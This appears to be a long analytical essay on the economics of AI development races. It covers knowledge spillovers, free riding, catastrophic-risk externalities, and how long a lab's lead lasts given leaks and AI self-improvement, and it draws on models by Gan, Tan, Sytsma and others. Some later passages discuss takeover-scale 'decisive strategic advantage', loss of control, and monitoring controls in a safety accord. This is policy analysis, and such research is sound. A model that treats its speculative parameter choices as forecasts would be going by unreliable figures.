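### When a race turns into a waiting game

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's firms choose how much research to do, but not when to do it. If one breakthrough is enough for everybody, timing becomes a contest of its own.

Suppose either of two firms can make a breakthrough for $60 million. If nothing spreads, the firm that makes it earns $100 million before research costs, and the other firm loses $20 million. If everything spreads immediately, each earns $70 million before research costs. If θ is the share of the breakthrough that spreads, and earnings change linearly with θ, the leader earns 40 − 30θ after paying for the research and the follower earns −20 + 90θ, in millions of dollars.

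With no diffusion (θ = 0), the leader makes $40 million and the follower loses $20 million, so each firm wants to move first. With full diffusion, the leader makes $10 million and the follower makes $70 million. Both firms prefer this to having no breakthrough, but each would rather be the follower. Either role is worth $25 million when θ is one half, and above that the race becomes a waiting game.

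A firm can therefore benefit from its rival's breakthrough without wanting to wait for it. In this example the follower starts to gain once θ exceeds 0.22, but until θ reaches one half it would still rather have been the leader.

Dasgupta (1988) analysed races and waiting games together in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied two firms competing to develop an innovation that could then spread by licence or copying. They found that the usual results about research races can fail when the firm that doesn't innovate benefits from the discovery. They also found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. This makes sense if a leader can apply a small improvement to more sales than its rivals can, whereas a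 major advance that everyone can copy would put smaller rivals on equal terms with the leader.

How long firms wait depends on what delay costs them. With full diffusion in the example, a firm that waits risks losing part of its $10 million for the chance of getting $70 million. In the balanced outcome, each firm moves at a random time, and the average delay before anyone does is

(follower's payoff − leader's payoff) / (2 × rate of decline × leader's payoff)

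If both payoffs decline by 10 percent a year, the delay averages 30 years. If they halve every twelve weeks, as a model's revenue share on OpenRouter did, the delay averages one year. One firm can also move immediately because it is sure the other never will. A waiting game is therefore less of a problem in a fast-moving industry, or in one where a particular firm is known to be impatient.

The same firms can race at some times and wait at others. *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (Dahl and Stokkereit, 2019) models two firms that decide when to invest in one of two technologies without knowing how profitable either will be. The first firm to invest has the market to itself for a while. The second sees how that choice turned out and can copy it at a lower cost or pay full price to try the other technology. With the paper's parameter values, firms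 hurry to invest first when market demand is in either of two separate ranges, and are mostly reluctant to go first outside them. Growth in the market can therefore start or stop a race even if diffusion stays the same.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) acknowledged in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that late entrants might free ride on the leading developer's research, and that this could outweigh the advantages of being first. They still analysed races, but described this as a study of more pessimistic scenarios in which going first has at least a moderate advantage.

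### Free riding on other firms' experiments

A firm can also free ride on knowledge of what works. Economists study this with models of strategic experimentation, in which several players repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one that may be good or bad. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed such a game in 1999, and most later work has used a simpler version that Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps developed in 2005. In their version, a bad risky option never succeeds, so one success proves that the option is good, while each failure makes everyone who sees it a little more pessimistic.

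If all results are visible, every experiment helps the other players decide what to do, but only one player pays for it. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) sets out this case with two players who take turns. Until one of them succeeds, the two together run exactly as many experiments as one player would run alone, even though the results are now useful to both.

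Suppose two labs think a new training method has a 50 percent chance of working. Each trial costs 1, and if the method works, a trial has a 20 percent chance of earning 10. Future payoffs lose 10 percent of their value each round. With free riding, the labs give up after five failures in total, when they think the method has a 25 percent chance of working. If they maximised their joint payoff, they would continue until seven failures. When the method does work, they abandon it 33 percent of the time under free riding, compared with 21 percent under the joint plan.

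Renault and colleagues then let each player see the other's choices but not its results. Players experiment at least as much as they do when results are visible. A lab that sees its rival continue can't tell whether the rival has succeeded or is still trying, so it stays more hopeful than if it had seen the failures. Labs also have a reason to bluff, because continuing after a failure may persuade a rival to run another experiment from which both can learn.

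The rival knows about this incentive, so bluffing can't keep the experiments going forever. Renault and colleagues prove that if neither player chooses at random, the players run at least the socially optimal number of experiments before giving up and at most twice that number, which is between 7 and 14 failures in the example. Secrecy therefore removes the underinvestment but can lead to too much experimentation.

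These models leave out competition for customers, which is important for AI labs. In the models, one player's success affects the other only through what the other learns from it. Labs that compete for the same customers have another reason to experiment, and secrecy would add to a race that already exists. The models fit best where labs have little business to take from each other, such as in early research that is years from a product.

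### Does a firm need to do research to use research?

All these free-riding results assume that knowledge is useful to whoever receives it. Cohen and Levinthal disputed this in *Innovation and Learning* (1989), arguing that firms do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. A firm that stopped its own research would understand less of what others found. More spillovers can therefore lead firms to do more research, because there is more to learn.

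Cohen and Levinthal (1990) called the ability to recognise, understand and commercially use outside knowledge *Absorptive Capacity*. They thought it depends largely on what a firm already knows about related subjects. Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that firms' research efforts can therefore reinforce each other. A rival's discovery makes a firm's own research more valuable, because that research lets the firm use the discovery.

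The small model shows how much difference this can make. We again assume three firms and full diffusion, but now a firm that does no research can use only a fraction s of what reaches it. The usable fraction rises linearly from s to 1 as the firm's own probability of a breakthrough rises to 1.

| Share usable without any research (s) | x each firm chooses | x the firms would choose jointly |
|---|---|---|
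| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

If firms can use half of what reaches them without doing their own research, a mild race replaces the public-goods problem. If they can use none of it without research, each firm does more research than the 0.40 it chose when nothing spread. Part of the extra effort is defensive, since a firm that can't absorb a rival's breakthrough loses customers to that rival. But diffusion raises research above the no-diffusion level only if s, the share firms can use without research, is below about 0.21. At higher values of s, needing research to absorb breakthroughs weakens the free-riding effect but doesn't reverse it.

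Cohen and Levinthal also tested their argument with regressions in the 1989 paper, and found that the ease of learning in an industry affects how strongly research responds to technological opportunity and to firms' ability to keep their results to themselves. Their 1990 study compared research spending as a share of sales with survey measures of technological opportunity, and found that spending was positively related to spillovers. This is evidence against a simple rule that more spillovers mean less research, but it is weaker evidence that spillovers cause more research, because industries with many promising ideas might have high levels of both.

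Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend heavily on experiments. This fits the absorption argument, but it doesn't show that these firms are producing their own breakthroughs. Research that helps a follower understand the last advance may contribute little to the next one, so total research spending could stay high even while every firm waited for another to try an expensive new idea.

The answer also depends on what spreads. A team needs considerable skill to turn a paper on reinforcement learning into a working model, so s is probably low for published methods. It is much higher for open-weight models, because a firm can sell access to one without knowing how to train it.

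## What changes when the breakthrough endangers every firm?

In the cases considered so far, a rival's breakthrough could take a firm's customers or give it useful knowledge, but it couldn't destroy the firm. AI developers think a breakthrough might do that. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) quotes this statement.

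The small model can include such a danger with one more number. Let h be the loss that each breakthrough imposes, in expectation, on every firm, including the one that makes it. If a breakthrough has a 0.4 percent chance of wiping out firms worth $1 billion each, h is $4 million. The maker counts only its own loss, while the industry loses h once for each firm:

private marginal gain = v − h + (N − 1)(1 − θ)b

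industry marginal gain = v[1 + (N − 1)θ] − Nh

The two are equal at

θ* = (b + h)/(b + v)

With v = 10, b = 15 and h = 4, the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.76, so ending the race requires more diffusion.

| θ | Each firm's x, no hazard | Joint x, no hazard | Each firm's x, h = 4 | Joint x, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
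| 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The danger makes each firm cut back slightly, by 0.04 at every θ. If the firms chose together, they would cut back by 0.12 or stop altogether.

If h is greater than v, a breakthrough does the industry more harm than good even when every firm gets all of it, so the firms would jointly choose to do no research. But firms that decide separately may still do some. With h = 12, each firm looks for breakthroughs as long as θ is below 0.93, because it can still take customers from its rivals.

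A hidden danger also makes the change in a firm's profits when a competitor succeeds an unreliable test of whether firms are racing. At θ = 0.7, they are racing, because a rival's breakthrough raises a firm's profit by 2.5 but adds 4 in expected disaster losses. Those losses don't appear in the firm's accounts unless the disaster happens, so the higher profit makes the race look like a public-goods problem.

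Free riding looks better when the technology is dangerous, because it reduces research. At full diffusion, each firm chooses a research level of 0.06, while 0.18 would be best for the firms jointly. If a breakthrough also causes an expected loss of 12 to people outside the industry, as much as the three firms lose together, then 0.06 is the best level for society. If outsiders lose more than that, even free-riding firms do too much research.

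We have assumed that diffusion doesn't change the danger. But diffusion could increase it if every firm that receives an advance builds its own dangerous system. If h rises from 4 with no diffusion to 8 with full diffusion, the threshold rises to 0.90. Spreading safety methods would have the opposite effect.

### How much faster do labs go when they race?

Gan adds time to this problem by modeling a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research, and spends a fixed 5 percent on safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Going slower allows more safety knowledge to build up but also means more months of danger. With Gan's numbers,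 the extra knowledge matters more.

A month of delay is therefore valuable, and Gan measures its value by how much it reduces the cumulative hazard H, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would strike, added up over the takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance. A month worth 1 percent lowers H by 0.01. The faster the labs are going, the more a month of delay is worth. Labs slow down until another month is worth no more than what they would lose by arriving later. Gan calls this loss the hurdle.

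If the labs agree on a common pace, arriving later costs them only the delay in getting their money. Gan sets this cost at 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. Some lab wins the commercial prize whatever the common pace, so the prize gives them no reason to hurry, and the hurdle is just the 0.25 percent a month.

Now suppose each lab chooses its own pace, but a lottery decides who wins the prize. A lab that slows down alone still loses 0.25 percent for each month of delay, but it removes only its own third of the total danger. It will therefore delay by a month only if a month's delay by all three labs would be worth at least 0.75 percent. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

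In the final case, speed also affects who wins. Gan uses a logit contest, in which each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ, or about 1.08 when κ = 0.075. The prize is half of everything the labs have at stake, so in a level race a one-month lead raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.5 percent (0.075 × ⅔ × ½). Adding the 0.25 percent from earlier payment makes a month worth 2.75 percent to the lab. Because the lab counts only a third of the danger, its hurdle is three times that, or about 8.3 percent.

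| | Gain to a lab from arriving a month sooner | Part of its own danger that a lab counts | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on research | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs agree on a pace | 0.25% | All | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| No contest | 0.25% | One third | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Contest, no hazard externality | 2.75% | All | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
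| Race | 2.75% | One third | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |

These are scenario inputs and their consequences, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, and then chose the κ that makes racing labs spend 50 percent of their compute on research. The bottom row is therefore an assumption, and the model calculates how far the other rows are from it.

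That distance depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. If a race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent, and an agreed pace lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. The contest also matters less, since removing it closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and an agreed pace, compared with 91 percent in the baseline.

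These percentages also depend on which force is removed first. In the baseline, if the labs already count all the danger from their own research, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The two forces multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to winning. Below a racing risk of about 12 percent, the hazard externality and impatience would together push labs past 50 percent research even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although Gan argues that the risk in the model should be higher because it is conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

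### Can one lab, or a safety accord, slow the race?

In Gan's baseline, if one lab alone slowed to the agreed pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent, and its two rivals would cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute. This unilateral slowdown would achieve 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

In late September 2026 five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they pursue the intended goals, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

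In Gan's model, the accord leaves the racing hurdle at 8.3 percent, so labs have as much reason to hurry as before. The accord could still lower the risk if audits led labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the labs would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, using all their remaining compute, and the risk would fall to 54 percent. If they did the same amount of safety research but agreed on a pace, the risk would be 4 percent.

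The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could spread safety knowledge between them without spreading capability research. In the small model, that lowers h and leaves θ unchanged, which moves the threshold back toward 0.60. Gan's results suggest that when safety research becomes more productive, labs speed up and cancel between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

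### What happens if labs publish everything?

In Gan's model, labs slow to the agreed pace if each immediately publishes every capability finding (Proposition 3). The labs then share one frontier, so none can get ahead and there is no longer a race between them.

The hazard externality disappears too. If only one of three labs does more research, the shared frontier arrives sooner and the total danger rises, each by a third as much as if all three had done more. Because both effects shrink by the same factor, the lab weighs them as the three labs would together, and its hurdle is 0.25 percent. Publication therefore does more than a lottery for the prize, which leaves the hurdle at 0.75 percent.

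The small model has the same symmetry. At full diffusion with h = 4, a breakthrough is worth 6 to its maker and 18 to the three firms together. Each firm gets a third of the benefit and a third of the danger, so the firms agree about whether the breakthrough is worth having. But each firm pays the whole cost of its own research, so it does too little research.

Gan's labs don't have this problem because the proposition assumes that contributing to the shared frontier costs nothing. Suppose instead that arriving a month sooner takes extra research, which costs each lab 0.05 percent of what it has at stake if all three share the work. Together they still want to hurry, since each gains 0.25 percent from the earlier date, and the agreed hurdle is the difference, 0.20 percent. A lab acting alone must do all the extra research itself, which costs it 0.15 percent and lowers its hurdle to 0.10 percent.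 Each lab therefore prefers to go slower than the three would agree to go. If each lab's share of the cost is above 0.083 percent, no lab acting alone will pay to bring the date forward, even if speed is harmless.

When firms must pay for research, full publication replaces the race with free riding. People outside the industry may prefer this outcome if a catastrophe would hurt them badly, because labs agreeing on a pace among themselves would not take outsiders into account. Users who would have benefited from earlier progress are worse off.

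In practice, labs also publish late and keep some of their research private. Suppose a lab could get 12 months ahead of its rivals if nothing spread, but published findings limit its lead to 3 months. With κ = 0.075, the 3-month lead multiplies the lab's odds against each rival by 1.25, while a 12-month lead would multiply them by about 2.5. Against two rivals that are level with each other, the lab's chance of winning the prize is 38 percent with the shorter lead and 55 percent with the longer one, compared with 33 percent if all three labs were level.

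But such a limit may not slow a close race much. When three labs are level, each is focused on gaining the next month of lead, which is worth as much as before. Diffusion has a stronger effect if it shrinks every lead in proportion, including short ones. Halving every lead has the same effect on the contest as halving κ. In Gan's calculation with half the κ, labs use 8 percent of their compute for research, takeoff lasts 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent.

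A three-month limit also protects a lab that drops capability research altogether. The lab would get the breakthrough three months late, with odds of 0.8 to 1 against each rival. Dropping the research saves no money in Gan's model, but it would save a real lab most of its research budget. If every lab reasoned this way, each would wait for another to make the breakthrough instead of racing.

Gan leaves out foreign labs, which complicate the matter further. A lab abroad could read everything American labs publish and keep its own findings secret. The American labs would then be racing again, against a competitor they had helped catch up.

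### Why might firms race toward something they expect to lose from?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms compete to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Even if the industry's total resources stay the same, adding firms shifts more of them toward speed, which raises the risk of disaster.

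The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that size, they expect to gain from achieving it. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

Tan gives the most extreme version of this argument. Two players race for a prize that goes entirely to the first to deploy AGI, and both suffer if the deployment goes wrong. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each player loses 500 in a catastrophe, and whoever deploys first has a 50 percent chance of causing one. A player that deploys first expects to lose 200, while a player that lets the other go first expects to lose 250. Deploying first is better by 50, which is the chance of success times the prize. The loss from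 a catastrophe cancels out because the player faces the same risk of it either way. Raising that loss to 5,000 wouldn't change the decision, although both players would be far better off if neither deployed.

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that the rival will go ahead anyway, with the same chance of disaster. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down reduces the total danger, so a greater danger can make it more cautious. The two models therefore differ on whether one firm's restraint prevents a disaster or only changes who causes it. Tan's assumption fits the last days before a deployment that one of two equally capable rivals is sure to make. It fits less well when years of development remain, because a slower pace would then give safety research more time.

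In both models, being first is very valuable, as it is in the small model when θ is low. One of Tan's remedies is to make the winner share the prize. If the loser in the example receives 30 of the 100, the advantage of going first falls from 50 to 20. An equal split would remove that advantage. Diffusion can have a similar effect without any agreement, because losing matters less to a firm that can soon build an equivalent system.

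Diffusion may also bring in more competitors, however, because free knowledge makes it cheaper to enter the race. In Gan's baseline, a fourth lab raises the hurdle from 8.3 to 10.6 percent. To bring it back to 8.3 percent, diffusion would have to shorten every lead by about 25 percent, or by almost 40 percent if a fifth lab also entered. Whether more diffusion slows the race therefore depends on how many new labs it creates and how much it reduces the reward for being first.

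### What if firms learn about the danger from each other?

Firms can also free ride on each other's experience of what is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that have each built an AI system and don't know whether it is safe. Each can deploy now or spend one period running tests, which may miss a danger. If a firm deploys, everyone learns whether its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the firm can withdraw it after one period but must pay for any harm it is liable for. If the system is safe, the firm keeps the larger share of the market when its rival enters later.

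To put numbers into their formulas, suppose that the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and that they have a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm with the whole market earns 100 per period from a safe system and loses 100 from an unsafe one. Firms that deploy together split the market and the losses equally.

| Dangers that tests catch | Early firm's later market share | Each firm if both deploy now | Firm that deploys alone | Firm that waits for it | Each firm if both wait | What firms do |
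|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 10 | 4 | 16 | 7 | Both wait |
| 90% | 60% | 10 | 4 | 16 | 14 | Both wait |
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 16 | 4 | 14 | Both deploy |

With weak tests, the firms would earn more together if at least one deployed now, because both would learn from its experience whether their systems were safe. But each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither learns this. With better tests, waiting is the right choice for both. But if a firm that deploys early can keep 90 percent of the market, then even with better tests each firm deploys immediately, although both would earn more by waiting, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

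What each firm expects its rival to do can also decide the outcome. If the tests catch 95 percent of dangers and the early firm keeps 90 percent of the market, each firm earns 17 when both wait. Deploying alone earns only 16, so neither firm wants to do it. But if a firm expects its rival to deploy, it will deploy too, because it would earn 10 by deploying and 4 by waiting.

What is best for the firms may again be bad for everyone else. In the top row, the firms would jointly prefer early deployment, but society, leaving users' benefits aside, would prefer them to wait if the total harm from an unsafe system were more than about 1.2 times the part the firms must pay for. Free riding would then prevent a deployment that would be profitable for the firms but too dangerous for society.

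In this model, information about safety spreads between firms, but the method for building the system does not. The two are connected, though, because labs that copy each other's methods probably also copy each other's flaws. Choi and colleagues find that when tests are perfect, more similar systems make a race to the bottom more likely. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms will have to compete for customers later, and an early start is worth more. They also find that when tests are imperfect and going early brings only a small advantage, similarity generally makes excessive waiting more likely, because a firm can learn more from its rival's experience.

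All this assumes the harm is small enough for the industry to survive and learn from it. The model fits a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice better than it fits a loss of control over AI, after which there might be no second period.

### Why does it matter whether firms can see each other slow down?

A firm that would stop if its rival did needs to know whether the rival has stopped. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms advance their technology until they decide to stop for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. A firm gains from a little more progress as long as the percentage increase in its profit is larger than the added chance of disaster. If another month of development would permanently raise its profit by 3 percent and had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the firm would continue. If the numbers were reversed, it would want to stop, provided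 its rival stopped too.

When firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never go past the point where stopping together is better for both. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and follow. If the news takes time to arrive, each firm would rather stop second, after seeing the other stop. With a short delay, the firms stop too late by roughly the length of the delay. If the delay is long enough, they may never stop, which makes disaster certain.

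Mistrust has a similar effect. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, both race until disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help here. It lets a firm show sooner that it has stopped, but it also means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

In this model, a firm that stops gains nothing from its rival's later progress and loses profit to the rival. If part of that progress leaked to the firm, it would lose less by stopping, which should make it easier to stop first. But a firm that gained enough from its rival's research might want the rival to continue, and the danger would remain.

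*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms pause and start again. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, which progresses at its own steady rate. If the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If the danger is high, keeping pace with safety research is still an equilibrium, but racing forever is not. This result is the opposite of Tan's because here a firm can avoid the danger for a time by slowing down, and its rival can respond.

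Keeping pace is harder when firms can hide their progress. Suppose each firm's newest system stays secret for a fixed time before the firm deploys it. A firm can then speed up and build a lead without its rival noticing. It keeps that lead even after the rival finds out and starts racing too.

The greater the danger, the longer firms can hide new systems and still keep pace with safety research instead of racing ahead of it. Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 60 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 55 percent, that safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and that firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. If getting ahead of safety research carries a constant 3 percent yearly risk of disaster, the firms can keep pace only if they hide new systems for less than about three months. At a 5 percent risk, the limit is 13 months, and at 10 percent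 it is three years. Below 2.5 percent, the firms race even if they hide nothing, and above 30 percent they can keep pace however long the delay. OpenAI's seven months between training and releasing GPT-4 would be too long at a 3 percent risk, but not at 5 or 10 percent.

Firms can shorten this delay without sharing their methods. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators working in the labs could report how far each lab has got. A rival would learn whether it was falling behind or could safely go slowly, without learning how to build the other lab's system.

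## How long does a lead last when knowledge leaks?

The small model left out time, but in practice knowledge leaks over months while the leader keeps moving. Suppose the leader gains p capability points a month, the follower's own research gains a fraction a of that, and leaks close a fraction δ of the gap G each month. The gap then changes at the rate

dG/dt = (1 − a)p − δG

A small gap grows, because the follower has little to learn, and a large one shrinks. The gap G settles at (1 − a)p/δ, where the two terms cancel. From then on both firms advance p points a month, so the follower reaches each level G/p months after the leader, a calendar lag of (1 − a)/δ.

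If the follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's and leaks close a tenth of the gap each month, the follower is five months behind. If the leader advances one point a month, that is a gap of 5 points.

### Why a steady lag can hide a growing advantage

The lag doesn't depend on the leader's pace, p. If both firms' research becomes four times as fast, the lag stays at five months, but the gap grows from 5 points to 20 because the leader makes four times as much progress in that time. A customer choosing between the two models would notice the gap in points rather than the lag.

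For a while the lag shrinks even as the gap widens, so someone who tracked only the lag would think the follower was catching up. Two months after research speeds up, the gap has widened to 7.7 points, but the lag has fallen to 1.9 months, because the follower is quickly passing levels that the leader reached slowly. After a year the gap is 15.5 points and the lag is still only 3.9 months.

The lag returns to five months only if the follower's research speeds up as much as the leader's and the leak rate stays the same. If the follower's research stays at its old pace, the lag grows to almost nine months and the gap to 35 points. If both firms' research speeds up equally and leaks also become four times as fast, perhaps because AI tools help the follower copy, the lag falls to five weeks and the gap returns to 5 points. The effect of faster AI research on a lead therefore depends heavily on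 whether copying speeds up as much as discovery.

### How long would the follower need if the leader stopped?

A follower five months behind would need more than five months to catch a leader that stopped advancing, because less knowledge leaks as the gap closes. Catching up takes ln(1/a)/δ, or 6.9 months in the example.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* applies this reasoning to two countries. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. If research speeds are constant, about a fifth of the follower's progress must come from its own research and the rest from leaks. If it were 6 points behind when the leader halted, it would close about 4 points in the first six months and the last 2 in the next six. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, leaks close 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supply 81 percent of the follower's initial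 progress.

The 81 percent is calculated rather than measured, and it is sensitive to the six and 12 months, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project's scenario. At constant speeds, a follower four months behind gets 94 percent of its progress from leaks, and one eight months behind gets 58 percent.

A leader can slow down a lot without losing its lead. It only has to match the pace of the follower's own research, because nothing leaks once the two are level. In Gan's model, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed, and the leader can match that with 0.86 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. Gan's three labs would choose to use only 0.06 percent if they agreed on a pace and had no foreign rival. If they did have one, it would overtake them at that pace after about 14 months.

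The time a follower needs to catch up can also shrink while the gap stays the same. Suppose both countries pause capability research but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly broke the pause at the start, it would catch up in 12 months. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have much more compute.

### What if a lead speeds up the leader's research?

AI labs use their own models to do research, so a better model may help its owner make the next advance sooner. Suppose each point of lead adds η points a month to the leader's pace. If s is the leader's basic advantage, (1 − a)p, the gap changes at the rate

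dG/dt = s + (η − δ)G

When leaks are stronger than self-improvement (δ > η), the gap settles at s/(δ − η). Otherwise it keeps widening.

For example, suppose the leader gains 2 points a month and the follower gains 1 point from its own research, so s is 1. With δ = 0.2 and no self-improvement, the gap settles at 5 points and the lag at 2.5 months. The table shows what happens if self-improvement begins after that.

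| η | Gap settles at | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 2 years | Gap after 5 years | Calendar lag after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 2.9 months |
| 0.15 | 20 | 11.8 | 15.5 | 19.3 | 3.9 months |
| 0.25 | No limit | 25.6 | 63 | 482 | 4.4 months |

At η = 0.25 the gap grows forever, but the follower's lag never exceeds about 4.5 months. The follower speeds up too, because it receives a fixed fraction of an ever larger gap. After five years its lag is only two weeks longer than at η = 0.15, where the lead has nearly stopped growing. It would be very hard to tell a limited lead from a runaway one by measuring the lag.

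Self-improvement also makes being first more valuable. An extra point of lead fades at a rate of δ − η a month, so it provides a total of 1/(δ − η) point-months of advantage, which is 5 without self-improvement and 20 at η = 0.15. Firms that would otherwise wait for each other's breakthroughs might therefore race, even though knowledge leaks just as fast.

### Do AI leads erode or become permanent?

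Economists and AI forecasters disagree about how long a lead lasts when knowledge leaks. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes one camp that expects rivals to invest and imitate until the lead is gone, as they have with earlier technologies. Sytsma's short essay of the same name gives the examples of Britain's early monopoly on industrial machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors. The other camp thinks AI may be different because a leader can use AI to extend its lead.

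Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even gradual AI progress could give one group a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take over the world. He later decided that one of his main arguments had an important flaw, and published an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He considers an AI transition like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

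The gap equation suggests that such a scenario would need research to speed up more than leaks do. If research becomes ten times as fast and the leak rate doesn't change, a five-month lead contains what used to be four years of progress. If leaks also become ten times as fast, the lead lasts two weeks and contains no more progress than before. Firms might well become able to read a rival's papers ten times as fast, but they probably couldn't hire away its researchers that much faster.

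Sytsma models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. A parameter λ plays the same role as η − δ, so it is negative when diffusion is stronger than self-improvement. But the leader can pull away even when λ is negative. Wide use of AI may generate data that improves the AI, which leads to wider use. Or the leader may spend its higher income on data centres, which let it use more AI and earn still more. This second route can work even if knowledge spreads fairly freely, because the follower can't copy a data centre.

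Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 percent of them, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. In 96 percent of these cases, AI was improving itself (λ > 0). Of the cases without self-improvement, 80 resulted from reinvestment in hardware and two from wider use. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it.

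These percentages mostly reflect the range Sytsma chose for λ. He drew values uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so about five eighths of the simulations assumed that a lead in AI quality is self-reinforcing. Roughly 78 percent of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 percent of the rest.

The range also assumes that diffusion is slow. At the bottom of the range, the quality gap closes at 30 percent a year, while in Gan's model leaks alone close more than 10 percent of the gap a month. Sytsma's λ describes the technology of a whole economy, which may spread more slowly than a training method does between labs, so his simulations probably make permanent leads between AI developers look too likely. He also notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would eventually stop growing, although it could still be very large.

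Recent data on released models suggest that leads erode. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, to measure how far 12 developers trailed their best rival in skills such as coding and mathematics. When the gap in a skill was 10 points larger, the developer's next release improved by 4.8 points more in that skill. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent.

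We would expect this if more knowledge leaks across a larger gap. But developers may have put more of their own research into their models' weakest skills, and Raman and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause. Arena ratings also can't show a lead that a lab keeps internal and uses for research, which is where self-improvement would start.

### How strong is the feedback from AI to AI research?

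*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) estimates how much AI research speeds up as AI improves. It examines when this feedback would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if labs stopped adding staff and chips.

They measure progress partly by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half as much compute to train an equally capable model. Efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so they assume that 15 percent more effort eventually brings 15 percent more efficiency. That gain raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by about one point. Progress can therefore sustain itself if each one-point improvement makes research 15 percent more productive, because this leads to another one-point improvement. To meet this condition, Claude Opus 4.8, which scores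 one point above Opus 4.7, would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

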